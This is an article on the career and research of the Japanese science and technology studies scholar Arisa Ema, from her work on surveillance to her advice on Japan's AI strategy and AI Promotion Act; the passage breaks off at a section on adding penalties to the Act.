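# Arisa Ema: from science and technology studies to advising on AI governance

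## Education, university posts and present positions

Arisa Ema (江間 有沙) is a Japanese scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. She is an associate professor at Tokyo College, an institute of the University of Tokyo. Since the mid-2010s, most of her research has examined how the public and the professions respond to artificial intelligence (AI), and how companies can report on its risks and open themselves to audit. She has sat on Japanese government AI councils since the second half of the 2010s, and in 2023 she joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

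Ema's online curriculum vitae, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, dates her Tokyo College appointment to November 2023. Since January 2017 she has also been a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute. She sits on the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which promotes the industrial use of deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most current AI. An earlier version of her CV lists 2018 as the year she joined the board. Her page at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy, *EMA, Arisa*, lists two courses she teaches in the academic year 2025, one of case studies and one on science and technology policy, both about AI and society.

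### What STS is

STS researchers use methods from sociology, history and philosophy to study who wanted a device, who has to live with it, and what its engineers and regulators took for granted. They usually do not build the technologies they write about. In the University of Tokyo's *A “general health practitioner” of AI and society* (2020), an interview that describes her position as of September 2019, Ema described two sides of the field, pointing out underlying problems in society and pressing society to do something about them.

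In her statement of purpose on the Tokyo College website, Ema writes that information technology reproduces the biases of its designers and of the society around them, including biases that nobody is aware of, and with them the existing distribution of power. In her view, bringing this to light requires dialogue between academic disciplines, industry and the public sector, which should begin by asking what kind of society people want to live in. She describes her research as developing methods for that dialogue.

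### Degrees and the research on surveillance

Ema came to AI through an interest in personal information. According to Kyoto University's *Arisa EMA*, a profile from her first academic post, she lived in several countries as a child and people kept asking her who she was, which made her curious about how others create and interpret information about "a person". She told the University of Tokyo that at one of her schools, a Steiner school in Sydney, pupils learned about ancient Egypt by making mummies, cooking the food of the period, writing hieroglyphs and doing Egyptian arithmetic, without separate textbooks for each subject. Her interviewer attributed her taste for working across disciplines to this schooling.

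Ema earned all three of her degrees in science and technology studies at the University of Tokyo: a BA in 2007, an MA in 2009 and a PhD in 2012. She was a visiting student at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex in Britain from April to June 2007, and at the Department of Science and Technology Studies of Cornell University in the United States from August 2009 to June 2010. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public research funder, supported her with a doctoral fellowship from April 2009 to March 2012.

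In 2007 she won the University of Tokyo's President's Award for Students with a paper on a system for monitoring children with radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that transmit an identifying number by radio when a tag reader is within range. In a 2009 article on the same subject, *安全・安心とプライバシーとの相克* (roughly "the conflict between safety, peace of mind and privacy"), Ema and the STS scholar Yuko Fujigaki asked why Japanese schools had accepted such a system despite worries about privacy. Kidnappings and murders of schoolchildren had become a serious public concern in Japan, and some schools had responded by attaching tags to children's school bags.

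Ema and Fujigaki gave a questionnaire to 576 pairs of parents and children at one private school, where the families had used the tags for a year and a half. They reported five findings:

- The respondents did not take the children's right to privacy seriously.
- They accepted the system whether or not they knew how RFID works.
- They understood that it did little for the children's actual safety and a good deal for the parents' peace of mind.
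- News reports of kidnappings influenced them more than crime statistics did.
- They wanted stronger systems, with satellite positioning and security cameras, that would make the children safer in fact.

The third finding provides the explanation. Japanese public debate often pairs *anzen* (safety, the absence of actual danger) with *anshin* (peace of mind, the feeling that there is no danger). The parents could tell the two apart and accepted a system that gave them *anshin*. Their technical knowledge made no difference, which is evidence against the common assumption that people's views of a technology depend on how well they understand it. Despite their doubts about the tags, the families asked for more monitoring.

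Ema and Fujigaki also warned that an outsider who eavesdropped on the tags' data could use it against the children, so a device that schools had adopted for reassurance might make them less safe. They recommended a discussion of whether to put RFID chips on children at all, but did not call for a ban. In identifying a problem and then asking for a public decision about it, they were already doing both sides of STS.

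The result is limited by its sample, families at a private school who had lived with the system for eighteen months. Their answers can show why users continue to accept it, but not how parents elsewhere would have weighed the same offer or why a school might have refused it. A strength of the study is that the children answered too, since it was their privacy at stake.

Her doctoral thesis, *情報化社会におけるセキュリティとプライバシーの相克* (2012), has the English title "Confrontation between Security and Privacy in Information Society: Public Attitudes towards Surveillance related Technologies". It widened the subject of the 2009 article from the users of one kind of tag to people's attitudes to surveillance technologies in general. Both Japanese titles use the word *sōkoku* (conflict), but the thesis title replaces "safety and peace of mind" with "security". The article is the best guide to how she studied such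 attitudes at the time. For it, she asked people who already lived with a technology what they thought it did for them. Her CV still lists surveillance studies alongside STS as her field.

### From Kyoto to Tokyo College

Ema has held posts at five university institutes since her doctorate. The table takes its dates from her CV and her Japanese ranks from *Ema Arisa 江間 有沙*, her entry in the National Institute of Informatics' national database of research grants.

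| Period | Institute | Rank in English | Rank in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 – March 2015 | Hakubi Center for Advanced Research, Kyoto University | Assistant professor | *jokyō* |
| April 2015 – March 2018 | College of Arts and Sciences, University of Tokyo | Assistant professor | *kōshi*, later *tokunin kōshi* |
| April 2018 – March 2019 | Policy Alternatives Research Institute, University of Tokyo | Assistant professor | *tokunin kōshi* |
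| April 2019 – March 2021 (March 2020 in her CV) | Institute for Future Initiatives, University of Tokyo | Assistant professor | *tokunin kōshi* |
| April 2021 – October 2023 | Institute for Future Initiatives, University of Tokyo | Associate professor | *junkyōju* |
| November 2023 – present | Tokyo College, University of Tokyo | Associate professor | *junkyōju* |

"Assistant professor" is used here for two Japanese ranks: *jokyō*, an assistant professor in the usual sense, and *kōshi*, a lecturer, which is one step higher. *Tokunin* marks a specially appointed post, and the University of Tokyo translates it as "project". This is why Tokyo Forum's *Ema Arisa* (2019), a speaker's page for a university conference, lists her as "Project Assistant Professor" in one line and "Assistant Professor" in the next.

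Her project at Kyoto, "Utility of Ambiguity", continued her work on privacy. She planned to study how ambiguous and uncertain data is lost when people visualize information, and whether such ambiguity could help protect privacy and security. For example, a map that shows only the district where someone is reveals less than one that marks the house. Kyoto University had appointed her until March 2017, but she left two years early for a post in Tokyo.

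Ema's grants and talks show her move from surveillance to AI more clearly than her job titles do. In 2012 and 2013 she led a project on how the paired terms *anzen* and *anshin* had become established in Japanese debate, and gave a paper on their rise in science and technology policy since the 1990s. In September 2013 she spoke to the Robotics Society of Japan about what society expects of a robot that gives people *anshin*. A month later she spoke at a conference in San Diego about the history in Japan of fuzzy theory, a mathematics of partial truth that manufacturers had built into household appliances around 1990. She also worked with colleagues on a game about lifestyle-related diseases, and later examined whether it could teach nursing students how a medical view of a patient's habits conflicts with the patient's own. By 2014 she had co-founded AIR, a study group on AI and society.

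AI then became her main subject. At the College of Arts and Sciences, where she belonged to a programme that trains "science interpreters", she led a grant project in 2015 and 2016 on a platform for dialogue about AI ethics. In June 2015 she gave a talk in Paris, "We've been Down this Road Before", on the AI boom and the role the social sciences and humanities might play in it. Her next two employers were policy institutes, and the focus of her grant work changed too. From 2018 to 2021 she took part in a project led by Hideaki Shiroyama, a University of Tokyo colleague, on the global governance of new information technology and biotechnology.

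Sources differ on when Ema's assistant professorship at the Institute for Future Initiatives ended. Her CV gives March 2020, a full year before her associate professorship began, while Tokyo College gives 2021. The grant database supports the later date, since it lists her at the institute in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and fiscal 2020 ended in March 2021. The database is not exact to the year, however, as it already lists her at the Policy Alternatives Research Institute in fiscal 2017, when, according to her CV, she was still at the College of Arts and Sciences. Even so, 2021 is more likely, because the earlier date would leave a year without a University of Tokyo post in an otherwise unbroken run.

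In the same year, April 2020 to March 2021, she also had a role at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), another national research institute. Her CV lists the role as "Visiting Researcher", while Tokyo College and Tokyo Forum's December profile, *EMA Arisa* (2021), use "Research Support Advisor". The second title is probably the formal one, because the profile appeared soon after the appointment, though it describes the role as current nine months after the end date in her CV.

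Ema left the Institute for Future Initiatives in October 2023. Some biographies still place her there, including the World Economic Forum's *Arisa Ema*, which also lists the rank she held before 2021. The institute's own page, also titled *Arisa Ema*, gives her correct affiliation.

Ema is an associate professor, although the heading of her biography on the World Health Organization's website, *Professor Arisa Ema*, calls her a professor. The biography's first line gives the correct rank, as do *EMA Arisa*, her entry in the University of Tokyo's staff directory, and *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, the Cabinet Office's membership list for a government panel on AI strategy. The grant database lists the same rank and the same institute for 2026.

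Ema's awards reflect her move from science and technology studies to AI governance. After her student prizes, she received a 2017 award from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, was named to the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" lists in 2018 and 2019, and received the University of Tokyo's Excellent Young Researcher title in 2021. She was a finalist for an AI-in-law prize at the Asia-Pacific Women in AI Awards in 2023, and in 2024 she received an award from the chairman of the council for Japan's Info-Communications Promotion Month.

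### The "general practitioner"

Ema is not an AI engineer. In the interview with the University of Tokyo, she compared herself to a general practitioner, because people come to her with questions about AI and society and she refers them to specialists in technology, law, policy or business. The comparison suggests broad knowledge without implying depth in any of those subjects. As the interviewer noticed, it is also incomplete, since a family doctor refers patients one at a time and Ema had for years been bringing the specialists together.

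She also said that she wanted to keep moving between outsider and insider, and between observer and performer. These pairs fit the two sides of STS fairly well. Researchers can point out a problem from outside an institution, but they often need a position inside it to get it to act. They may later have to study policies they helped to write, a difficulty Ema did not discuss in the interview. She spoke of staying agile, and said she preferred to recruit a new team for each theme, in small, short-lived organisations, because AI changes quickly.

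## Research on how people and professions respond to AI

In 2014, Ema co-founded AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility), a study group on AI and society, after a dispute over the cover of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) journal. The cover showed a robot in the form of a young woman, with a broom in her hand and a cable running from her back. Critics on social media objected that the drawing tied women to housework. In an early 2020 interview with APF Canada, a foundation concerned with Canada's relations with Asia, Ema said that JSAI set up an ethics committee after the controversy, and that the incident prompted her and her colleagues to start AIR. Matsuo (2017), writing as the committee's chair, also dates the committee to 2014 but does not say why it was founded, so its link to the cover rests on Ema's account.

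With Hirotaka Osawa, Hiromitsu Hattori and Naonori Akiya, Ema wrote a case study of the dispute for a 2015 conference on human-computer interaction. Tokyo College lists it as *Ethics and Social Responsibility: Case Study of a Journal Cover Design Under Fire*, a title that treats choosing a cover as part of a researcher's professional responsibility. All four then worked on a survey of attitudes to intelligent machines, which AIR ran with a public research funder. AIR also wrote a report on AI for the National Diet Library, which does research for Japan's parliament, and Ema and Hattori (2018) published an English translation.

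### The stakeholder survey

Earlier surveys had mostly asked when machines would equal humans. In *Relationships between humans and machines*, a short Japanese paper on the AIR survey, Ema objected that this question treats technology as a force that develops by itself. She wanted to know how people and machines would share tasks over the next ten years. The questionnaire therefore avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and asked about "intelligent machines and systems", meaning services that sense what a person needs and act in advance. The examples included self-driving cars, machine medical diagnosis, phone services that advise on decisions, and household appliances that can converse.

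The first round ran from 1 to 7 December 2015. The team sought replies through the mailing lists of academic societies and of Japan's science-fiction writers, Facebook groups, and flyers at a symposium. It received 822 replies and dropped 21 that it could not classify. A survey company supplied another 500 from the general public. Ema, Akiya and colleagues included science-fiction writers because many AI researchers say the genre has influenced their work, as they explain in *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main English article on this round.

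| Group | Respondents | Men | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 110 | 88% | 90% |
| Humanities and social science researchers | 112 | 77% | 82% |
| Policy makers and research funders | 79 | 86% | 82% |
| Science-fiction writers, editors and other creative workers | 45 | 78% | 24% |
| Other scientists and engineers | 455 | 91% | 93% |
| General public | 500 | 50% | 6% |

A second round in February 2016 added 500 people through the survey company: AI researchers in private firms, lawyers, government and think-tank staff, media workers and religious professionals.

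Respondents considered eight areas: driving, childcare, elder care, life decisions, health management, creative work, disaster response and military activity. For each, they chose whether humans should act alone, use machines as tools, supervise machines that take the lead, or leave the task almost entirely to machines. They could also answer that they did not know.

Respondents were most willing to rely on machines for driving, disaster response and military activity. They wanted humans to lead in creative work and in decisions such as whom to marry or which job to take. The public chose "humans alone" more often than any other group in all eight areas, while the creative workers were most in favour of machines. Opinions differed most on driving, which about 40% of both the AI researchers and the creative workers would leave almost entirely to machines, compared with about 10% of the public.

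People who trusted machines often gave the same reasons as people who trusted humans, saying that their choice made fewer mistakes or was more reliable. The team concluded that researchers should study how much people trust one another as well as how much they trust machines.

Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016), in *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, suggest that people accept machines more readily where society has to reach a consensus than where individuals decide for themselves. The danger involved in some tasks could explain the pattern about as well. A machine can search a collapsed building or scout enemy ground without risking a life, whereas choosing a career involves no such danger. The results from the eight areas studied do not show which explanation is correct.

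AI researchers in the survey tended to think that experts should decide the direction of research. They worried little about unpredictable risks and were rather reluctant to share their expertise with other communities. Creative workers were just as enthusiastic about the machines but much more worried about the risks. They were also the group most interested in helping to assess the effects, while the public was the least interested. Respondents most often said that ethical, legal and social implications should be considered at the stage of practical use, rather than at the stages of ideas and basic research. This result was awkward for Ema and colleagues, who open their article by calling for the public and other groups to take part from the early stages.

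The figures for the professional groups are weak evidence about whole professions. Of the 822 replies, 464 came from a single network of science and technology experts, and only 64 of the roughly 4,300 people on JSAI's mailing list answered. Nine in ten of the AI researchers were men and nine in ten had graduate degrees, whereas half of the public sample were women and few had studied beyond a first degree. Part of the gap over driving may therefore reflect sex or education rather than profession. The team called the study preliminary.

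The survey's respondents were considering the ten years to 2025, and they answered well before generative AI, which produces text, images and music on request, came into wide use. When they gave their views on AI in creative work, most of them had never tried it.

### The JSAI guidelines

Ema sat on JSAI's ethics committee. Her biographies, including the World Economic Forum's, mention only her membership, so no particular article of the guidelines can be credited to her. The committee drafted a code in the first half of 2016, debated it in public at JSAI's annual meeting that June, collected comments online and from ethics specialists, and revised it in December. JSAI's board approved it in 2017.

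Eight of the nine articles in *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) address the society's members. Members must obey the law, protect privacy, avoid bias when they develop AI, and never use AI with the intention of harming others. Article 5 makes them responsible for "keeping AI under control". Article 7 requires them to verify the effects of what they build and warn all of society of any potential danger they find. It also says that people who report misuse must not suffer for doing so.

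Article 9 applies the same rules to AI. An AI must follow them "in the same manner as the members of the JSAI" if it is to become a member, or "quasi-member", of society. Matsuo compares this to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and adds that readers who grew up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon can easily imagine AI as a member of society. He also mentions the European debate on legal personhood for robots. Article 9 is hard to apply because the guidelines do not explain what it would mean for a program to respect privacy or act with integrity as a person does. Matsuo presents that difficulty as the purpose of the article, which he hoped would start a discussion of what it means to be a member of society.

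### Sorting medical AI by type

From January to June 2019, Ema ran six seminars on AI in medicine with Katsue Nagakura, who worked for the medical news site m3.com, and Takanori Fujita, a health-policy researcher at Keio University. The sessions covered general practice, gastroenterology, internal medicine, genomic medicine and ophthalmology, and ended with a symposium on trust. For *Trust in Medical AI*, an early report on the work, the researchers drew a diagram of a doctor's workflow and asked participants what held medical AI back. Their answers included accuracy, safety, convenience, security and cost.

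Ema, Nagakura and Fujita (2020), in *医療 AI ソフトウェアシステムの開発と実装を推進するためのタイプ分類の提案* (roughly "a proposal for classifying medical AI software by type"), argue that doctors, patients and officials need other measures of a medical AI system in addition to accuracy, which engineers tend to use. They sort systems into six types by what the technology requires, how it changes the work of medical staff and what it does for patients.

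| Type | What the AI does | Example or setting |
|---|---|---|
| A | Helps collect and enter patient information | Dictation into electronic records |
| B | Offers a second opinion after the doctor's own judgement | Detecting aneurysms in brain scans |
| C | Analyses first, and the doctor acts on the result | Rating polyps during an endoscopy |
| D | Guides a doctor who lacks expertise in the field | Areas without a specialist |
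| E | Diagnoses without a doctor, with other health workers present | A pharmacy or optician's shop |
| F | Diagnoses without any health worker | A phone app |

The same endoscopy software can be type B if it double-checks a doctor's finding, or type C if it points out a possible cancer during the examination. The purpose also affects how accurate the software has to be, since a type B system can be useful for catching oversights even if its accuracy is not high. Developers and doctors should therefore agree on the type before they build the system, including the doctor's screen.

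Japan permitted only types A to C. A follow-up study, *Questionnaire Survey Investigating Trust in Medical AI* (Ema, Nagakura and Fujita, 2020), cites a December 2018 health ministry notice under which AI is "only a support tool" and physicians remain responsible for decisions.

Ema and colleagues chose the word "type" because of what they heard in the seminars, where medical professionals told them to rule out full automation as a goal for the time being. The "levels" used for self-driving cars suggest progress towards that goal, so the researchers describe their six types as independent, with no progression from A to F. Their recommendations, however, favour some types over others. They expect type B to serve only for a transitional period, and they write that truly patient-centred medicine will need types D, E and F, which would require changes to the health system. They also want patients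 to have a right to hold their own data in digital form, and developers of type A systems to structure records so that others can reuse them.

The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Proposal for Type Classification for Building Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an English summary, presents the types as an aid to discussion among doctors, engineers, patients and policy makers. That is a fair description, since the study did not test whether people who use the types trust a system more or make better decisions about it. Patients also had a small part in the study. The seminar programme lists 17 speakers, including doctors, company executives and a ministry official, but identifies none as a patient representative.

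### Avatar robots in schools

In *Staying connected* (2024), Celia Spoden, of the German Institute for Japanese Studies in Tokyo, and Ema studied avatar robots that schools were already using for children who could not attend. The robot sits on the child's classroom desk. The child controls it from home or a hospital bed, looks around through its camera and talks through its speaker, while the class sees only the robot. Spoden and Ema compared the Norwegian robot AV1 in Germany with the Japanese robot OriHime in Japan. Between August 2022 and March 2023 they interviewed eight people in Germany and eleven in Japan who had helped to introduce the robots, including teachers, hospital coordinators, education officials and staff of the two manufacturers.

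The countries differed mainly in who ran the schemes. In Germany hospital teams led them, often with money from charities for children with a particular disease. Sick children received the robots for a limited time, with the goal of returning to school. In Japan education boards and schools led the schemes and rented the robots with their own budgets or with help from foundations. Teachers there also found other uses for idle robots. Children with sensory sensitivities followed noisy music lessons from a quiet room, students with severe disabilities tried out jobs, and one child who felt sick on entering school watched the class through OriHime until they could bear to go in.

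Privacy rules slowed the German projects. The schools interpreted European data protection law as requiring written consent from every teacher and every child or guardian in the class, so one classmate's refusal could keep the robot out. A coordinator thought such hurdles favoured children with well-connected and persistent parents. Japan had no comparable legal requirement, but some schools and boards refused because nobody had done it before.

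Interviewees in both countries said that the robots helped children keep their friends and made it easier to go back to school. They also said that some children disliked the attention, and that pupils in one class bullied a child by turning the robot to face the wall. German coordinators feared that a robot could encourage an anxious child to withdraw further.

These accounts probably make the robots look better than a wider sample would. One manufacturer or a hospital coordinator introduced the researchers to most of the interviewees, and the German organisers put forward only cases in which the child had recovered and returned to school. Spoden and Ema could not observe lessons and kept the interviews with children and parents for a separate publication. The study is more informative about the obstacles to such a scheme than about how much it helps.

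### The two books and the society people want

Ema has written two general books on AI. *AI shakai no arukikata* ("A Traveler's Guide to the AI Society", 2019) presents AI through the people who deal with it. She told APF Canada that her recent book introduced how different groups talk about AI "in their own words". *AI to shakai* ("AI and Society", 2021) uses pictures and diagrams, and its subtitle, "Engaging with Technology to Open the Future", implies that readers can help shape the technology. Both books reflect the view in her statement of purpose that technology reproduces existing bias and power, so the first question is what kind of society people want.

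In the slides for her keynote talk *人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会* ("Artificial Intelligence and Our Society"), Ema explains that machine learning carries existing discrimination forward because it finds patterns in past data and relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. She calls AI a mirror of society, and sometimes a distorted one. In 2020, about 8% of Japanese company presidents were women. Ema asks her audience whether the designer of an image search that returns mostly men for "president" should leave the results alone, match them to the real proportion or match them to an ideal.

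Her main example is COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Journalists called it unfair because, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black people high-risk more often than others. Its developer called it fair because its predictions were equally reliable for every race. Both claims can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 80% of those rated high-risk reoffend and 80% of those rated low-risk do not. If 50 people reoffend in group A and 32 in group B, the program must have rated 50 people high-risk in A and 20 in B. Among those who do not reoffend, 10 out of 50 in A were rated high-risk (20%), but only 4 out of 68 in B (6%). Ema concludes that mathematics cannot determine which kind of fairness a court should want, so society has to decide.

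To help people decide such things, she uses a workshop that also appears in the 2019 book. Participants write everyday tasks on sticky notes and sort them by whether they would hand them to a machine and whether a machine could do them within about ten years. When they disagree, they split the task into parts. "Cooking", for instance, becomes making the meal and clearing away the dishes, and they may agree on only one of these. The survey's questions were much the same, but respondents answered alone and could not split tasks.

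Ema points out that human judgement can be more of a black box than a machine's, and that a biased AI system can reveal a bias that people had overlooked. She has also looked for bias among the people who write AI rules, noting in the 2020 interview that women made up 13.8% of the group behind the Japanese government's 2019 AI principles, compared with 43.1% of its European counterpart.

In the interview and the keynote slides, Ema discusses the dangers of discrimination, facial recognition, deepfakes and well-meant plans that end in a dystopia. She does not mention catastrophic risks such as human extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

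### Whether dialogue constrains developers

A company can take part in every dialogue Ema proposes and still release the product it had planned. JSAI's guidelines are open to this objection, since Matsuo wrote that there was no pressing plan to check whether papers or research projects complied with them. He was open to a firmer approach if most members and the public wanted it. The survey is also discouraging, because the AI researchers who answered it preferred to leave the direction of research to experts.

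Ema knows that timing makes the problem worse. Her slides include the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. The dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict before people use it, and the technology is hard to control once they do. Her closest reply to the objection is to start earlier and involve more people. In KAKEN's *2016 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* on her grant project, she wrote that making different values visible through surveys and interviews was not enough, and that more people had to be able to join the discussion. She planned a setting in which they could notice changing values early and experiment safely. Her plan answers the complaint that dialogue comes too late, but it gives developers no new reason to listen.

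Her own examples suggest that they do when someone has the power to stop or restrict the system. The slides mention a chatbot that its operator shut down after it made discriminatory remarks, limits on police use of a facial recognition system that was less accurate for dark-skinned women, and a recruitment tool that its developers abandoned because it marked women down. In each case, someone with that power used it after the bias came to light. Parents in the German schools had such power because the schools read the law as requiring their consent. Their worries therefore mattered, and some sick children waited months for a robot or never got one.

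## Advising the Japanese government and international bodies

Ema has sat on government AI councils since at least 2016, but as an adviser she cannot stop a system or decide a policy. Outside experts on a Japanese council comment on civil servants' drafts and may submit their own papers, but ministers make the decisions.

The first AI Basic Plan, Japan's national AI strategy, went through this procedure in the autumn of 2025. On 12 September Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for AI strategy, presented a rough outline to the other ministers. A week later he asked a panel of sixteen experts, including Ema, for advice. The panel discussed the next version of the outline on 4 November, and the cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

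The September meeting lasted 100 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's record. Each expert would have had about six minutes if no minister or official had spoken. Experts can also comment in writing. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC did so when she missed a meeting in April 2026, and officials read her comments aloud.

### The 2016 advisory board and the 2019 principles

By September 2016 Ema was a member of a Cabinet Office advisory board on AI and human society. Yuko Harayama, a member of the government's main science council, chaired the board. Another member was Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo AI researcher who chaired JSAI's ethics committee. The topics listed in the minutes of the board's fourth meeting were case studies, the debate about AI abroad, and the results of a call for public comments.

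Ema then joined the Cabinet Office council that wrote the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. At its sixth meeting, in October 2018, the members included executives from the technology companies NTT Data and Hitachi, a director of the Japan Medical Association, and the head of a group that promotes technology for older people. The council released the principles in 2019. They start from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and set out seven principles:

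- **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe basic human rights, and people should decide for themselves how to use it.
- **Education and literacy:** everyone should have the chance to learn what AI can and cannot do.
- **Privacy:** the use of personal data must not harm a person's freedom, dignity or equality.
- **Security:** society should weigh the benefits of AI against its risks and work to reduce those risks.
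- **Fair competition:** no country or company should use its hold over AI or data to dominate others unfairly.
- **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI should not discriminate unjustly, and people should be able to get an explanation of how it is used.
- **Innovation:** universities, companies and governments should work together across borders and share data.

The principles are not law and carry no sanctions, but they remained a reference point. At the September 2025 meeting, Masaya Mori, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, asked the government to use them as the basis for its policies on AI and employment.

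### The AI Strategy Council

The government set up the AI Strategy Council in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. Its original membership list has eight experts: four academics, three company heads and a lawyer. Matsuo chaired the council, and Ema was the only STS scholar and the only woman among the experts. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, took part in the first meeting. The ministers on the list included Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister.

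The council's first task was to sort out the issues that generative AI raised for policy. On 26 May 2023 it discussed a provisional list of them, for an hour with ministers and officials, then for two hours among the experts. Ema was one of six members who submitted papers, according to the Cabinet Office's summary minutes, *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

The AI Strategy Council's remit soon widened. According to *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the agenda for 7 November 2023 covered the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7's initiative on advanced AI), guidelines for companies, access to training data, technical skills and the AI measures in an economic stimulus package. Because the meeting lasted only 40 minutes, much of the work must have taken place elsewhere, in papers and in talks with officials.

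The council also helped prepare Japan's AI law. On 4 February 2025 it met jointly with a study group on the legal framework, and the summary minutes list Ema as present. Matsuo chaired both bodies. In June, Kiuchi told the council that the government had based its AI bill on the interim report drawn up that February, according to *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The report was a joint product, so it does not establish Ema's own position on the bill.

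### The AI Promotion Act and the Expert Panel

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the Act came fully into force on 1 September. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the Act was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the technology. The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and all the other ministers, and required the government to write a Basic Plan. It also allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice.

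The Act places few obligations on companies. According to *日本の AI 法制* ("Japan's AI legislation", 2026), by the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, Article 7 is effectively the only one of the Act's 28 articles that addresses businesses. It requires them to cooperate with government policy, but no article sets a penalty. More detailed expectations are in guidelines without legal force, including one that the Headquarters adopted in December 2025 under Article 13.

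The AI Strategy Expert Panel advises on the Basic Plan and the guidelines. It first met on 19 September 2025 and elected Matsuo chair. All eight members of the AI Strategy Council moved to the panel, and eight others joined them.

| Background | From the 2023 council | New in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Arisa Ema, Yoshihiro Kawahara, Yutaka Matsuo, Shinichi Yamaguchi | Naoto Ikegai |
| Companies | Hiroaki Kitano (Sony), Yohei Sadoshima (Cork, which works with manga artists and writers), Kunihiro Tanaka (Sakura Internet) | Ren Ito (Sakana AI), Masaya Mori (Hakuhodo DY), Miho Naganuma (NEC), Yosuke Okada (ABEJA) |
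| Law firms | Jun Okada | Shinnosuke Fukuoka |
| Public and international bodies | None | Yuko Harayama (Global Partnership on AI), Akiko Murakami (Japan's AI Safety Institute) |

Four of the sixteen members are women, a larger share than on the 2023 council or in the group behind the 2019 principles. Company executives hold seven seats, more than any other group. Ema is still the only STS scholar.

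The panel's work continued after the first Basic Plan because the government intends to revise the plan at least once a year for the time being. The panel began discussing changes in April 2026, and the cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July.

Ema has also advised the education and communications ministries and local authorities in Tokyo and Kobe. In November 2025, she was on the communications ministry's study group on AI governance.

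### What Ema argued on the panel

The panel's minutes summarise each member's main points under that member's name. They are therefore a better guide to Ema's views than her membership of any council, though they do not give her exact words.

In September 2025 Ema asked the government to add the word "trustworthy" to the slogan in its draft plan, which aimed to make Japan "the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI". She argued for the change on grounds of diplomacy as well as safety. In her view, other countries trusted Japan because it had mediated between the United States, which put innovation first, and the European Union, which put regulation first. She thought a slogan about ease of use alone would leave out that advantage.

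She returned to the subject at the second meeting, on 4 November. According to the minutes, she said that Japanese AI should be known as trustworthy. She also said that *hanten kōsei* (roughly "turning the tables and going on the attack"), a phrase ministers had used to describe Japan's recovery from a slow start in AI, could cause misunderstanding abroad. Harayama disliked the phrase too, because it presented Japan as a country trying to catch up.

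Ema's effect on the wording is hard to judge. After the rough version of September, an outline of the plan still used the slogan without her word in its first chapter title. But Kimi Onoda, who had succeeded Kiuchi as minister, spoke repeatedly of "trustworthy AI" when she opened the November meeting. The government was already using the term, so its appearance in a later document would not be enough to credit Ema.

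Ema's most developed proposal is for the government to reward companies that govern their AI well, much as ESG investing directs money to companies with good environmental, social and governance records. In November she described Japan's approach to AI governance as agile and not dependent on binding law, and she wanted these rewards to make voluntary rules effective. In April 2026, according to the minutes of the fourth meeting, she asked for the national strategy to include such incentives in its investment targets, so that the returns would go to responsible developers.

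This gives developers a reason to listen, which her plans for public dialogue did not. But it works only if investors can tell which companies govern their AI well. A company can publish an impressive policy and ignore it, and ESG investing has long faced complaints that companies exaggerate their virtues. The incentive would also be weak for a developer that didn't need Japanese investment.

Ema disagreed with some colleagues about numerical targets for AI use. In November Mori supported targets across all age groups and discussed a goal of 100% among government staff. Ema warned that such simple targets could make using AI an end in itself, with offices adopting it only on paper. She preferred to count the concrete examples of use that organisations shared with one another. Jun Okada worried that targets would draw resources away from important matters that are hard to measure. Ema's measure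 would probably be more useful to an office that did not know where to begin. However, it would not show how widely people used AI, and organisations might share only their successes.

She also spoke about people whom an economic strategy could overlook. At the September meeting she asked the government to include "the dignity of each individual" in the plan, which recalls the first value in the 2019 principles. She argued that AI could help people live independently and stay connected to society, as the avatar robots in her later research did for some children. She wanted those who design and run AI systems to take care not to further disadvantage vulnerable people.

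At the same meeting Ema raised military AI. The draft plan included security and defence, which she thought Japan had not discussed enough at home. She called for an open debate among companies, universities, officials and the public, including people with practical experience. The minutes record no similar request from any other member. As with the school tags, she asked for public discussion rather than a ban.

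In April 2026 she said that many companies hesitated to go beyond trials of AI not only because of technical and legal problems but also because they worried about ethics, fairness and culture, where there is no single right answer. She wanted the government to include philosophers, anthropologists and other scholars of the humanities and social sciences in its discussions with engineers, and gave the EU and Singapore as models. The proposal would benefit her own field, but the panel's membership supports her point, since engineers, executives and lawyers hold most of the seats.

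### The plan to add penalties

At the April meeting, Ikegai, a law professor, pointed out a weakness in the AI Promotion Act. Article 16 lets the government collect information about AI, but companies provide it voluntarily. He asked how the government could make its guidance more effective and said the Act needed continual improvement.

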